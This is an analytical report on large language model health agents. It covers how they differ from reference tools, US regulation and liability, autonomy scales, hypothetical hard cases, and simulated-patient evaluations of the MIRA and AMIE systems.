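# Large language models as autonomous health agents: safety, oversight and responsibility

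## Language models in health care and the rules medicine already has

Health agents are computer systems, built on large language models, that take on part of a patient's care over several steps. One might ask a patient about symptoms, read the medical record, decide what should happen next, and then order the test or send the prescription. A reference tool only supplies health information, and the reader decides what to do with it. In 2026, much of the use of language models in medicine is still for reference. But software companies now sell agents to hospitals, the US government is funding one that would treat heart patients, and Utah has begun a pilot in which an agent renews prescriptions. Medicine has long-standing rules about who may do these things and who is responsible for the results. Lawmakers and courts wrote those rules for trained people and manufactured products, and a health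 agent resembles both.

### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It answers a question piece by piece, picking each word or part of a word according to probabilities it computes. Developers train it further on worked examples and human ratings until its continuations are mostly useful answers. Unless someone supplies a source, what it writes about a drug dose comes from patterns in its training text. The picking is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Some answers are fluent but false, an error called hallucination. In *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI in heart medicine, Chen, Qin and Chen (2026) contrast language models with older predictive programs, such as one that detects an irregular heartbeat from a wearable sensor. The older programs do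 one narrow job and return the same output for the same input, which makes them easier to test in an ordinary clinical trial.

To make an agent, developers put the model inside a loop. The software around the model gives it a goal, a record of everything done so far and a list of tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured request such as "fetch this patient's last three potassium results". An ordinary program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the loop reaches a limit set by the developer. The agent's memory consists of notes that the software saves outside the model and feeds back in later. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example, the Personal Health Agent. A user asks whether they are getting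 fitter, and the system filters three months of activity data, computes an average running speed for each week and fits a trend line.

In a hospital or clinic, an agent's tools usually connect it to the electronic health record (EHR), the provider's file of a patient's notes, test results, diagnoses and orders. The agent's permissions there can matter more than the quality of the model. An agent that can only read the record affects treatment by informing or misleading someone, but the same model with permission to write orders can start or stop a drug.

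Xu and colleagues reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it used intermediate results to guide later steps, called outside tools or databases, kept memory across steps, or coordinated several modules. Asking a model a single medical question did not qualify. This definition is broad enough to include a chatbot that searches a drug database, even though the search itself does not affect a patient's treatment. A safety assessment therefore needs a narrower definition, covering only systems whose decisions or actions affect care. Most of the research in the survey was limited to benchmarks and controlled settings, but the search for studies ended in October 2025, and companies have released many more systems since.

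### A dizzy patient, step by step

Suppose a 72-year-old woman takes two tablets for high blood pressure and has felt dizzy for a week. Software can now play some part in every step of her care, though only indirectly in the physical examination.

A doctor seeing a patient who feels dizzy starts with the history. "Dizzy" might mean that the room spins, that she nearly faints or that she is unsteady on her feet, and the likely causes differ. The doctor asks whether it comes on when she stands up, whether her tablets have changed, and whether she has fallen or noticed black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. Sudden dizziness with slurred speech or double vision may be a stroke and needs an ambulance. Software can hold this conversation, and some research agents already ask a series of questions to narrow the possibilities, but Xu and colleagues list choosing clinically appropriate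 follow-up questions as an open problem. The problem is serious because a patient who does not know that black stools matter may not mention them.

The doctor then measures her blood pressure while she is lying down and again within three minutes of her standing up. A lasting fall of 20 points in the upper number or 10 in the lower is orthostatic hypotension, a common side effect of blood pressure tablets. The doctor also feels her pulse, listens to her heart and watches how she walks. A language model can talk her through a reading with a home cuff, or take in data from a watch, but then the quality of the examination depends on her. After the examination, the doctor orders tests of her blood salts and kidney function, which some of these tablets disturb, as well as a blood count for anaemia and perhaps a tracing of her heart's rhythm. A person still has to draw the blood, but an agent with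 ordering rights can request all of these tests and interpret the results.

Language models look strongest at diagnosis. The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare*, a briefing from a US bioethics institute, cites recent studies in which models diagnosed from written case reports as accurately as clinicians. The briefing adds that this accuracy holds for information doctors have already collected and organised. That condition matters for this patient, because if nobody measured her blood pressure while she was standing, a model cannot work it out from her record.

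Suppose her pressure falls when she stands. The doctor might lower a dose, swap a drug, advise her to get up slowly, or leave the tablets alone. A lower dose makes a broken hip less likely but perhaps makes a stroke more likely. Under-treatment is already common. According to Chen and colleagues, over 40 per cent of patients with established cardiovascular disease have uncontrolled blood pressure despite medication. Software can recommend any of these options and, if it has access to a prescribing system, carry one out. Its operators decide whether it needs a clinician's approval first. A week or two later, someone should check whether the dizziness has gone and measure her pressure again. Software is well suited to making these follow-up calls and sending reminders, which short-staffed clinics often fail to do.

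### How medicine secures good conduct

The professionals in this story need licences. In the United States each state decides who may practise medicine, nursing or pharmacy, and practising without a licence is an offence. Doctors earn a degree, pass examinations and work under supervision before they treat patients alone. A licence also limits what its holder may do. A pharmacist may dispense the woman's tablets but generally may not diagnose her dizziness. A state board can suspend or withdraw a licence, and licensing is effective largely because it applies to a named person who could lose their career.

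The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if, roughly, it is not a drug and its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software can qualify. Riskier devices face stricter requirements. The maker of a blood pressure cuff usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while the maker of a new pacemaker must provide evidence that it is safe and effective. Because the definition depends on the maker's intention, the wording of a product's stated purpose has legal consequences. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition, on condition that a health professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation.

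Malpractice law applies after a patient has been harmed. Courts judge the clinician against the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the same situation. A patient who sues must show that the clinician owed her a duty, fell below that standard and so caused her injury. If the doctor renewed the tablets without asking about the dizziness, and she then fell and broke her hip, expert witnesses would tell the court what a competent doctor would have asked. A bad outcome alone is not enough, so she might have no claim if she fell even though the doctor had asked, measured and adjusted the dose sensibly.

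Professional ethics underlies the law, and clinicians often learn it as the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Beneficence, the duty to do good, is the reason to treat the patient's blood pressure. Non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, is a reason to worry about her falling. Respect for her choices, or self-determination, requires telling her enough to decide for herself, and she may well prefer a slightly higher risk of stroke to being afraid of standing up. Justice concerns who gets care and on what terms, including whether she can see a doctor this month. The principles are not ranked, so when they conflict someone has to use judgement.

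In most of these arrangements, a clinician stands between the product and the patient. According to the Hastings Center briefing, a clinician who sends a message drafted by a model remains legally responsible for it. The briefing finds no clear answer about who is accountable when a consumer chatbot wrongly reassures someone at home and that person delays urgent care. An agent that lowered the woman's dose by itself would be doing work that requires a license, but the law would still treat it as a product.

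### What is in use in late 2026

Most people encounter these systems as consumer assistants. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In July the company began letting adult users in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data, so that ChatGPT can compare a new test result with earlier ones. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using this data. An earlier version had a separate space for health conversations, but more than 70 per cent of health conversations among people with access took place outside it, so users can now let ChatGPT draw on their records in any conversation. The dizzy patient could ask about her tablets on a Sunday night with her medication list already loaded. Most health conversations happen outside clinic hours, according to message data in OpenAI's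 *Keeping patients first*.

*Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) announced Microsoft's equivalent in March. The product can draw on records from over 50,000 US hospitals and other providers. Microsoft says it answers more than 50 million health questions a day, a figure that The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* attributes to the Copilot assistant and the Bing search engine together. The figure therefore gives little indication of how many people consult the assistant, and it cannot be compared with OpenAI's weekly count of people. Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare in January. Amazon released a health chatbot the same month to members of its primary care chain, One Medical, and in March announced its extension to all US customers, Healthcare Dive reported. In a survey described in OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), three in five US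 adults said they had used AI for their health or health care in the previous three months. OpenAI has an interest in a high number, and the question covers everything from symptoms to preparing for an appointment.

OpenAI and Microsoft both present their assistants as supporting professional care. Gross and colleagues write that Copilot Health "is not intended to diagnose, treat, or prevent diseases", wording that closely follows the legal definition of a medical device, presumably on purpose. A user who describes her dizziness and reads that her tablets are a likely cause may not distinguish this from a diagnosis.

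Clinicians also use language models heavily. In an American Medical Association survey, 81 per cent of physicians reported using AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Much of this use involves reading and writing. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a model that a European university hospital built into its EHR. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mainly to find information and help with documentation. Since September 2026, hospitals have been able to connect ChatGPT to EHRs from Epic, a large supplier. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) gives typical questions, such as what has changed since the patient's last visit. These are reference tools,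 however much of the record they can access, because the clinician reads the summary and makes the decision.

Agents inside clinics are newer, and most of their work so far is clerical. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), published on 16 November, describes agents that operate existing software as a person would, by clicking, typing and moving between applications. When a doctor recommends an MRI scan, staff have to find the supporting details in the record and enter them in the insurer's portal, and an agent can take over that work. The company is also applying the agents to referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports a test on simulated EHR inbox tasks. In one, the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver and a chart note.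 It left the instructions unsent and the note unsigned until a clinician approved them. Reviewers rated 99 per cent of its actions clinically safe across 325 tasks. If one task in a hundred goes wrong, a clinic that runs a thousand a week depends on somebody catching ten errors. OpenAI lets each organisation configure the approvals, so the strength of that check depends partly on the customer.

The word "agent" in a product's name does not reliably indicate what the product does. In August, Oracle's Clinical AI Agent gained billing codes, chart review and dictation, all of which are paperwork tasks (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*). Heidi, which began with automatic note-taking, has gone further and now sells agents to carry out tasks arising from a visit (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly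 Visit Tasks*).

Clerical and clinical work can be hard to separate, as Amazon's Connect Health agents show. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that these agents, from the company's cloud division, now answer patients' phone calls, book appointments and take requests for repeat prescriptions. Amazon says the system has cut about a minute from calls at UC San Diego Health, which had averaged four minutes. It also says the agents give no clinical advice and pass urgent concerns to staff. But a patient who calls for a repeat prescription might mention in passing that she nearly fainted that morning. Software that decides whether her remark is urgent is performing triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care and where.

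In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US federal funding body, launched ADVOCATE, a programme to develop an agent that cares for people with cardiovascular disease around the clock. Chen and colleagues give the agency's reasons: more than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of the disease, and nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. The agency chose development teams in June for a three-year effort, according to Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*. The teams are to seek FDA authorisation to diagnose and treat, which Microsoft says it does not intend to do. Shroff thinks the programme matters more because it pushes the FDA to define a lasting route to approval for autonomous agents.

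## When a language model stops being a reference tool

The people who build these systems and those who use them disagree about what an agent is. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. Developers mostly described agents in terms of planning, memory and tool use. Those closer to patients meant something narrower, such as automating a workflow with concrete steps. One professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword". The same product could be an agent to one person and only a tool to another. If something goes wrong, the maker can say that it only sold a tool, while the hospital can point to marketing that promised an autonomous system.

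### What the definition includes

A health agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a health goal over several steps and decides or carries out actions that affect a patient's care. Requiring a language model excludes fixed automation, which runs one narrow procedure every time. An example is IDx-DR, which is highly autonomous but only checks photographs of the retina for eye disease in adults with diabetes. According to AdvaMed (2025), a trade association for device makers, it gives a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

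Requiring several steps excludes a model that answers one question and stops. Xu and colleagues did not count such a model as an agent either. One review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, usefully separates how autonomous a system is from whether it is an agent. For example, software that works out a treatment plan and then waits for a doctor's approval is an agent with little autonomy.

"Decides" is the difficult word, because decision support software also reaches conclusions about individual patients. A program might read a patient's record and recommend an antibiotic to her doctor. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, lists the four conditions for the exclusion that Congress wrote into device law in 2016:

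- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

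Software that meets these conditions is still close to a reference tool. The doctor can see why the program recommends the antibiotic, and she may know something about the patient that makes it a bad choice. She also has to write the order herself. If the program sends the same recommendation to the patient, most of these safeguards disappear.

### Three possible tests

Perhaps a language model stops being a reference tool when it changes something outside the conversation by placing an order, sending a prescription or making a referral. An auditor can easily apply this test by reading the list of tools that the software may call. Another review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026), grades agents similarly, by the actions their operators permit, and separates a system that chooses among approved calculators from one that writes orders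 or messages patients. But the test would include an agent that only books appointments, and it would leave out a chatbot that talks a patient out of calling an ambulance, because the chatbot only produces text.

A different test is whether the system directs a specific person to take a specific action, as in "skip tonight's dose". This covers the chatbot and the ambulance, but also the program that recommends one antibiotic to a doctor, who can easily say no. Direction is also hard to measure. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper, reports the agency's view that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". A worried patient will probably read "Most people with your results stop this drug" as an instruction, although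 it only describes what other people do.

Another test is whether a competent person weighs the output before it takes effect, whatever form the output takes. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) uses this test to define an autonomous diagnostic agent as a system that analyses data about a particular patient without a clinician's input and produces an output meant to be acted on, with no mandatory human review first. The definition covers symptom chatbots that people in Ghana reach through their mobile phones, as well as software in Tanzania that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which is fixed automation. Brown and Yamoah define agents this way because accountability usually follows whoever made the decision, and it becomes unclear when no clinician has endorsed the output.

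However, a lack of review is not enough to make something an agent. A man who reads in a leaflet that grapefruit interferes with his cholesterol tablets, and stops eating it, has also acted without review, but the leaflet is not an agent. Brown and Yamoah avoid this problem by requiring data about a specific patient. A person is competent to weigh an output only if they have the knowledge to recognise an error, the relevant facts about the patient, and enough time and authority to reject what the system proposes.

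The tests work best together. A system makes a decision if it chooses a specific action for a specific patient and then either starts it or tells someone who is not competent to judge it to carry it out. The system's autonomy then depends on whether a competent person approves the choice before it takes effect. Software that drafts an order for a doctor to sign is a health agent with low autonomy, while software that recommends an antibiotic to the doctor is decision support. A chatbot that questions a patient and then tells her to skip a dose is a health agent whose decision nobody checks. Choosing to do nothing is also a decision if the system's job is to choose.

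Some products combine these categories. The FDA cleared one of them, UpDoc, in December 2025. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a review by the consultancy Innolitics, describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The language model talks to the patient and the protocol determines the result, so most of the deciding is fixed automation. But if the model misunderstands what the patient reports, the protocol will correctly apply its rules to false information.

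### Two scales of autonomy

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, surveyed the tests that researchers use for medical language models and sorted the models' uses into four levels:

- **L0, inform.** The system explains medical ideas in general terms and gives no personal advice. A typical question is "What is MRI?"
- **L1, transform and aggregate.** It extracts, structures and combines information, for example by pulling the medication list out of a discharge note, but it does not reason about what the patient needs.
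- **L2, decision support.** It makes recommendations about an individual, such as whether an MRI scan is appropriate. It cannot call tools or change the record, and a clinician has to review the recommendation and decide.
- **L3, agents under supervision.** It plans a task and uses tools to prepare actions. It might assemble earlier results, draft an order and place it in a queue, but the order takes effect only when a clinician signs it.

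The scale ends there. Ye and colleagues mention agents that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without a signature for each one, but only as a future possibility. This matched practice at the time, as nearly everyone Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed that autumn said that a human still oversaw every system in clinical use. The scale now needs a level for such agents because of Utah's pilot.

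Other scales do go further, but they number their levels differently. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), level 3 is the highest of three levels, at which an agent runs a whole clinical workflow with minimal oversight. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) reproduces a scale from 0 to 5 on which an AI works alongside humans at level 3 and without them only at level 5. Customers therefore learn very little about an agent's autonomy when a company advertises it as a "level 3 medical agent".

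The FDA took a different approach in August 2026. Its non-binding discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets out a grid with two axes, with risk increasing along both. The first axis describes what a function does and how independently it does it. Another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), lists the four positions on this axis: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second axis describes how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

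The table places the same examples on both scales. The FDA's paper gives the positions on the activity scale for the risk score, the chest pain advice and the two autonomous treatments. The other placements are inferences from the definitions.

| Example | Level in Ye and colleagues | FDA activity axis | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining what an MRI scan is | L0 | Non-directive information | Limited |
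| Extracting a medication list from a discharge note | L1 | Non-directive information | Depends on what is missing |
| Estimating a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke | L2 | Non-directive information | Moderate |
| Urging a patient with chest pain to go to hospital | L2, but without a clinician | Action-directing information | Severe |
| Telling a patient to stop a blood thinner | L2, but without a clinician | Action-directing information | Severe |
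| Drafting an order for a doctor's signature | L3 | Supervised action | Depends on the order |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, unreviewed | Above L3 | Fully autonomous action | Lower |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, unreviewed | Above L3 | Fully autonomous action | Severe |
| Renewing a prescription, unreviewed | Above L3 | Fully autonomous action | Depends on the drug |
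| Deciding overnight whether to wake a patient with low glucose | No clear level | Action-directing information, if it alerts her | Severe |

The survey's scale does not distinguish the sore throat from the stroke. An unnecessary course of antibiotics may cause a rash or an upset stomach, but clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding in the brain if the stroke was a bleed. The FDA's second axis accounts for this difference in potential harm. Its grid also covers recommendations read by patients, whereas Ye and colleagues assume at L2 that the reader is a clinician. But the survey defines more exactly what a system may do at each level, which helps a hospital set permissions.

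Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that developers cannot tell from the grid whether a function is a medical device, or how a position on the grid corresponds to the three existing classes of device. The FDA also asked for comments on testing and monitoring, which are relevant to who may authorise an agent.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the usual engineering account of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly right. The probability that an error reaches a patient is the probability that the system makes the error multiplied by the probability that nobody catches it. Independence affects the second probability but gives no information about the first. Suppose one system errs in 50 cases per 1,000 and a reviewer catches 40 of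 the errors, while another errs in 2 cases per 1,000 and has no reviewer. The supervised system lets through five times as many errors. A regulator would still need good evidence that the second system's error rate is that low, and such evidence is harder to collect when no clinician reviews the cases.

### Four hard cases

A man of 70 takes a blood thinner because his irregular heartbeat makes clots more likely. He notices bruises on his arms and describes them to a chatbot, which asks several questions and then tells him to stop the drug until they fade. Although the chatbot has changed nothing outside the conversation, it has chosen an action for a particular patient, who may not know that bruising is common with these drugs or that stopping could expose him to a stroke within days. The chatbot is acting as a health agent, and no competent person weighs its decision. According to Hall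 Render's account of the FDA paper, adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the advice less directive. If the man had asked one question and received one answer, the system would not strictly be an agent, because an agent must take several steps, but he would be in the same danger. Regulators therefore have good reason to examine individual outputs as well as types of system.

Suppose an agent drafts an order for a new drug and a doctor signs it in three seconds. This is formally prior review, because a clinician approves the decision before it takes effect. The system counts as supervised on both scales, and Brown and Yamoah's definition excludes it because review is mandatory. Three seconds may be enough to approve a repeat blood test for a patient the doctor has just seen. But the doctor cannot check in that time whether the patient's kidneys can clear the new drug, so nobody has reviewed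 that part of the agent's decision. Under the FDA's guidance on decision support, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition of independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the recommendation. The guidance concerns emergencies, but a doctor with 80 orders to sign may have just as little time. The agent then has more autonomy in practice than it was designed to have, and changing the definition would not fix this oversight problem.

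An agent that renews a prescription takes an external action. A renewal is a new authorisation, even if a doctor chose the drug and the dose long ago. An automatic refill at a pharmacy is clerical, because it dispenses what a doctor has already authorised. Whoever renews blood pressure tablets for the dizzy 72-year-old woman has in effect judged that nothing since her last appointment makes them unsafe. A pharmacist will see the prescription before she gets the tablets and may catch a wrong dose or a dangerous combination, but usually can't tell whether anyone asked about dizziness. The pharmacist's check can therefore leave part of the decision unexamined.

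In the last case, a woman with diabetes wears a sensor that measures her glucose every few minutes. At night an agent reads the measurements and her notes on meals and insulin, and is supposed to wake her if she is in danger. One night her glucose falls, but the agent predicts that it will recover and doesn't wake her, and she sleeps through a dangerous low. The agent took no external action, directed nobody and produced no output for anyone to weigh, so none of the three tests covers the case if we read them literally. But she went to sleep relying on the agent in a way that nobody relies on an encyclopaedia. The agent's task was to decide whether to wake her, so not waking her was a decision.

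The FDA's guidance includes this kind of failure in its description of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Such failures are errors of omission, in which people fail to act because nothing prompted them. The guidance also treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device even if only doctors use it. Waking her unnecessarily would be a failure too. If the agent did so every night, she would probably switch it off. The FDA's discussion paper counts both too little and too much escalation as safety problems. A simple alarm with a fixed threshold would wake her more often than necessary, but she would know exactly which reading would trigger it.

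### The argument that advice is only information

Some would object to calling the chatbot in the blood thinner case an agent at all. It gave advice, and the man himself stopped taking the drug. The argument runs as follows:

1. Text on a screen changes nothing in a patient's care until somebody acts on it.
2. The patient is free to follow the advice, ignore it or ask someone else.
3. When a person freely acts on information, the decision belongs to that person and not to whoever supplied the information.
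4. A chatbot that advises patients therefore only supplies information, and it remains a reference tool however specific its advice is.

This view is partly right. Adults are entitled to make their own medical decisions, including bad ones, and they have long used books, websites and relatives to help them. Someone who cannot see a doctor for a month may be much better off with specific advice than with none. If the law treated every personal answer as a medical act, companies might offer only vague answers, which would most hurt the people with the least access to care.

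The weak step is the claim that acting freely makes the decision entirely the patient's. The man with the bruises was free to refuse the advice but lacked the knowledge to judge it. Lay people often cannot detect a medical error, especially when the explanation sounds reasonable and omits a fact they have never heard of. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry greater risk for this reason. The agency sees a parallel with the independent review condition in its decision support rules, though Arnold & Porter add that the two frameworks do not match precisely.

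The argument would also excuse doctors. A doctor who tells a patient by phone to stop a blood thinner has produced only words, and the patient can ignore her, but nobody concludes that she merely supplied information. If the advice was careless and the patient had a stroke, a court would ask what a competent doctor would have said. A defender of the argument can reply that the doctor's duty comes from her licence and her relationship with the patient, which a chatbot lacks. This may explain who is answerable for bad advice, but if the doctor and the chatbot gave the same instruction for the same reasons, it does not show that only the doctor made a decision.

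A medical book describes people in general, and readers must judge whether the description fits them. Much of the skill in medicine lies in that judgment. A chatbot makes it for a patient when it uses his medication list and his answers to its questions about his bruises. Patients cannot check either source, but the book is easier to doubt because its author plainly knows nothing about them.

The objection shows that advice to patients is sometimes more than information, but not that such advice is always dangerous or that governments should forbid it. Patients can catch some errors more easily than doctors can, such as a summary that lists a drug they never took. Someone who has adjusted her own insulin for 30 years may judge a suggested dose better than a junior doctor can. Studies of lay users address how often they notice bad advice. It hardly matters whether anyone checks the advice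 when little harm can follow, as in the FDA paper's example of hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy.

Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers, rather than to health professionals, meet the definition of a device. The agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software, so a product can legally be a device and still reach the public without review.

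### If autonomy is a matter of degree

Another reply is that some advice amounts to a decision, but no one can say where decisions begin. Several people interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues thought of agency as a spectrum, and the FDA's paper treats directiveness as a continuum. A single conversation can cover most of that range. A patient asks what a blood thinner does, then whether bruising is normal, then what people usually do about it. By the tenth message the chatbot is telling him what to do tonight, though no single message turned it from a reference tool into an agent.

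The change from reference tool to agent is gradual, but a dividing line is still useful. Blood pressure is also continuous, and doctors need a number at which to begin treatment. They choose one by comparing the harm of treating too many people with the harm of treating too few, and they accept that patients just above and just below it are nearly the same. Some uses of a language model will be similarly hard to classify, but we can still tell a model that serves as a reference by explaining what MRI means from one that prescribes a drug without approval.

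The reply does show that a single label for a whole product will not work. ChatGPT can explain a word in one message and tell a patient what to do in the next. As the law firm WSGR points out, the FDA's framework rates individual functions for this reason. The agency is also considering how to assess conversations as they would realistically unfold. If it does so, a maker that wants to call its chatbot a reference tool would have to show that it remains one throughout a conversation.

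Autonomy is hard to define, but for any one kind of decision a hospital can ask a fairly definite question about who sees the decision before it takes effect and has the knowledge, facts and time to reject it. A hospital that uses an agent to draft orders should be able to name that person. If it cannot, it should treat the agent as acting alone. This matters more when an error could do more harm, so a hospital might reasonably let an agent treat strep throat unsupervised long before it lets one treat a stroke.

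## Competence: how health agents compare with doctors

On 17 June 2026, *Nature* published two studies in which agents built on language models managed cases as well as doctors did, and better by several measures. A second language model played the patients in one study and actors played them in the other, so how far the results apply to real clinics depends on what each test required.

### What different tests can establish

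A high score on written-out questions with agreed answers shows that a model can answer such questions, provided it did not see them in training. The questions also supply the clinical findings, so the model does not have to work out which ones to look for.

A simulated case is more demanding than a static test because the agent has to question the patient, choose medical tests and settle on a plan. Researchers can assess competence at this by running whole consultations, having experts grade them, and giving doctors the same cases. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* warns that a model that does well on static tests may still fail when it has to call tools, keep long records or carry a conversation through to a decision.

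To establish that a health agent is fit to act on real patients, researchers have to let it make decisions, track the patients' outcomes, and compare them with those of similar patients who had ordinary care. Even a realistic simulation cannot replace this. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) presents a test made of simulated consultations and states that it was not designed to estimate effectiveness in real patients or to support claims that a system is ready for autonomous use.

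### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, built an agent called MIRA and gave it a simulated EHR not connected to a working hospital. Each case begins with the patient's main symptom, such as abdominal pain. MIRA then chats with a language model that plays the patient and answers only from the history in a real patient's notes. If MIRA asks about something the notes leave out, the simulated patient says they don't know.

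At any point, MIRA can use one of 11 tools to request examination findings, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs, schedule operations or admit the patient. The tools offer more than 85,000 options in total. The software accepts only valid codes, so MIRA can order the wrong test but not one that doesn't exist. When it orders a scan, the software returns the report from the real patient's record. The case ends when MIRA admits the patient with a diagnosis.

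The 574 cases came from patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia, pancreatic cancer and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's final one in 88.9 per cent of cases. It missed only 2 of 148 appendicitis cases but more than a quarter of pneumonia cases.

Two groups of German doctors then worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patients and tools. MIRA was right in 87.8 per cent, four board-certified specialists in 78.1 per cent, and a mixed team of four residents and two specialists in 71.1 per cent. MIRA also followed treatment guidelines more often, by about 35 percentage points on average. In pancreatitis, for example, it was more likely to prescribe intravenous fluids.

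The interface may explain part of this gap. MIRA ordered about half of the blood tests that the Boston hospital had run, while the specialists ordered 28 per cent. Ferber and colleagues deliberately left out the ready-made panels that let a doctor order a dozen common tests at once. Selecting each test separately is tedious for a person but trivial for a program. A referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* raised a similar objection to an earlier draft, writing that the task suited an AI agent better than a human.

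Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose diagnosis on admission corresponded to their final one, so the doctors who originally saw these patients had reached roughly the right answer within hours. This was a reasonable way to make sure the records held enough information, but it excluded many of the cases in which emergency doctors go wrong. The results therefore provide little evidence of how MIRA would perform on those cases.

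A specialist checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions, no allergy conflicts and no doses unsuitable for weak kidneys. Of 468 individual prescriptions, 11 had the wrong numerical dose and 15 the wrong route, such as a tablet in place of an injection. The absence of dangerous interactions is encouraging, but the sample is small. As a rule of thumb, a problem that never appears in *n* cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 5 per cent.

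Ferber and colleagues also created 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism to test whether MIRA would admit the right patients. It admitted all 38 who needed a hospital bed, but also 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients and 6 of the 20 embolism patients who could have gone home. Most doctors would rather admit a patient unnecessarily than send home one who needs a bed, although unnecessary admissions would strain a hospital with no free beds.

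In another experiment, Ferber and colleagues changed one patient trait at a time. Changing the patient's sex lowered MIRA's diagnostic accuracy by 10 points. The drop was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the researchers describe MIRA's performance as stable. However, the uncertainty range for the drop was 2.5 to 17.5 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss of accuracy.

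Ferber and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The simulated patients gave more orderly accounts than frightened people in an emergency department do. The Boston records are available to registered researchers, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of them, and the scores may be an upper bound. In their first reports, the referees also complained that the draft compared MIRA only with the mixed team, that language models did most of the grading, and that every patient in the dataset had needed admission. The published version addresses much of this by adding the four specialists, cases of patients who could go home, and checks in which a doctor who did not know the source of each answer agreed with the automatic graders at least 94 per cent of the time. It does not resolve the referees' complaint that each patient fitted one of eight diagnoses. Elderly patients with pneumonia,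 heart failure and a new drug reaction are ordinary in a real emergency department, but the study included none.

### AMIE over three visits

Besides a diagnosis, the dizzy woman needs someone to decide what to do about her tablets and check later whether it worked. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's research system AMIE on this kind of decision. AMIE has two agents. The dialogue agent chats with the patient, replies within seconds, and keeps a running summary of the case across visits. The planning agent takes up to a minute to retrieve clinical guidelines, write four draft plans, and merge them into one that cites the guideline behind each recommendation.

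Actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits, and consulted both AMIE and one of 21 primary care doctors by text chat. Three specialists graded every plan without being told who had written it. They rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95 per cent of first visits, compared with 72 per cent for the doctors. By the third visit, the figures were 98 and 81 per cent. The largest differences were in precision. AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough in 96 per cent of first visits, compared with 62 per cent for the doctors. The doctors did not do significantly better on any of the 15 measures.

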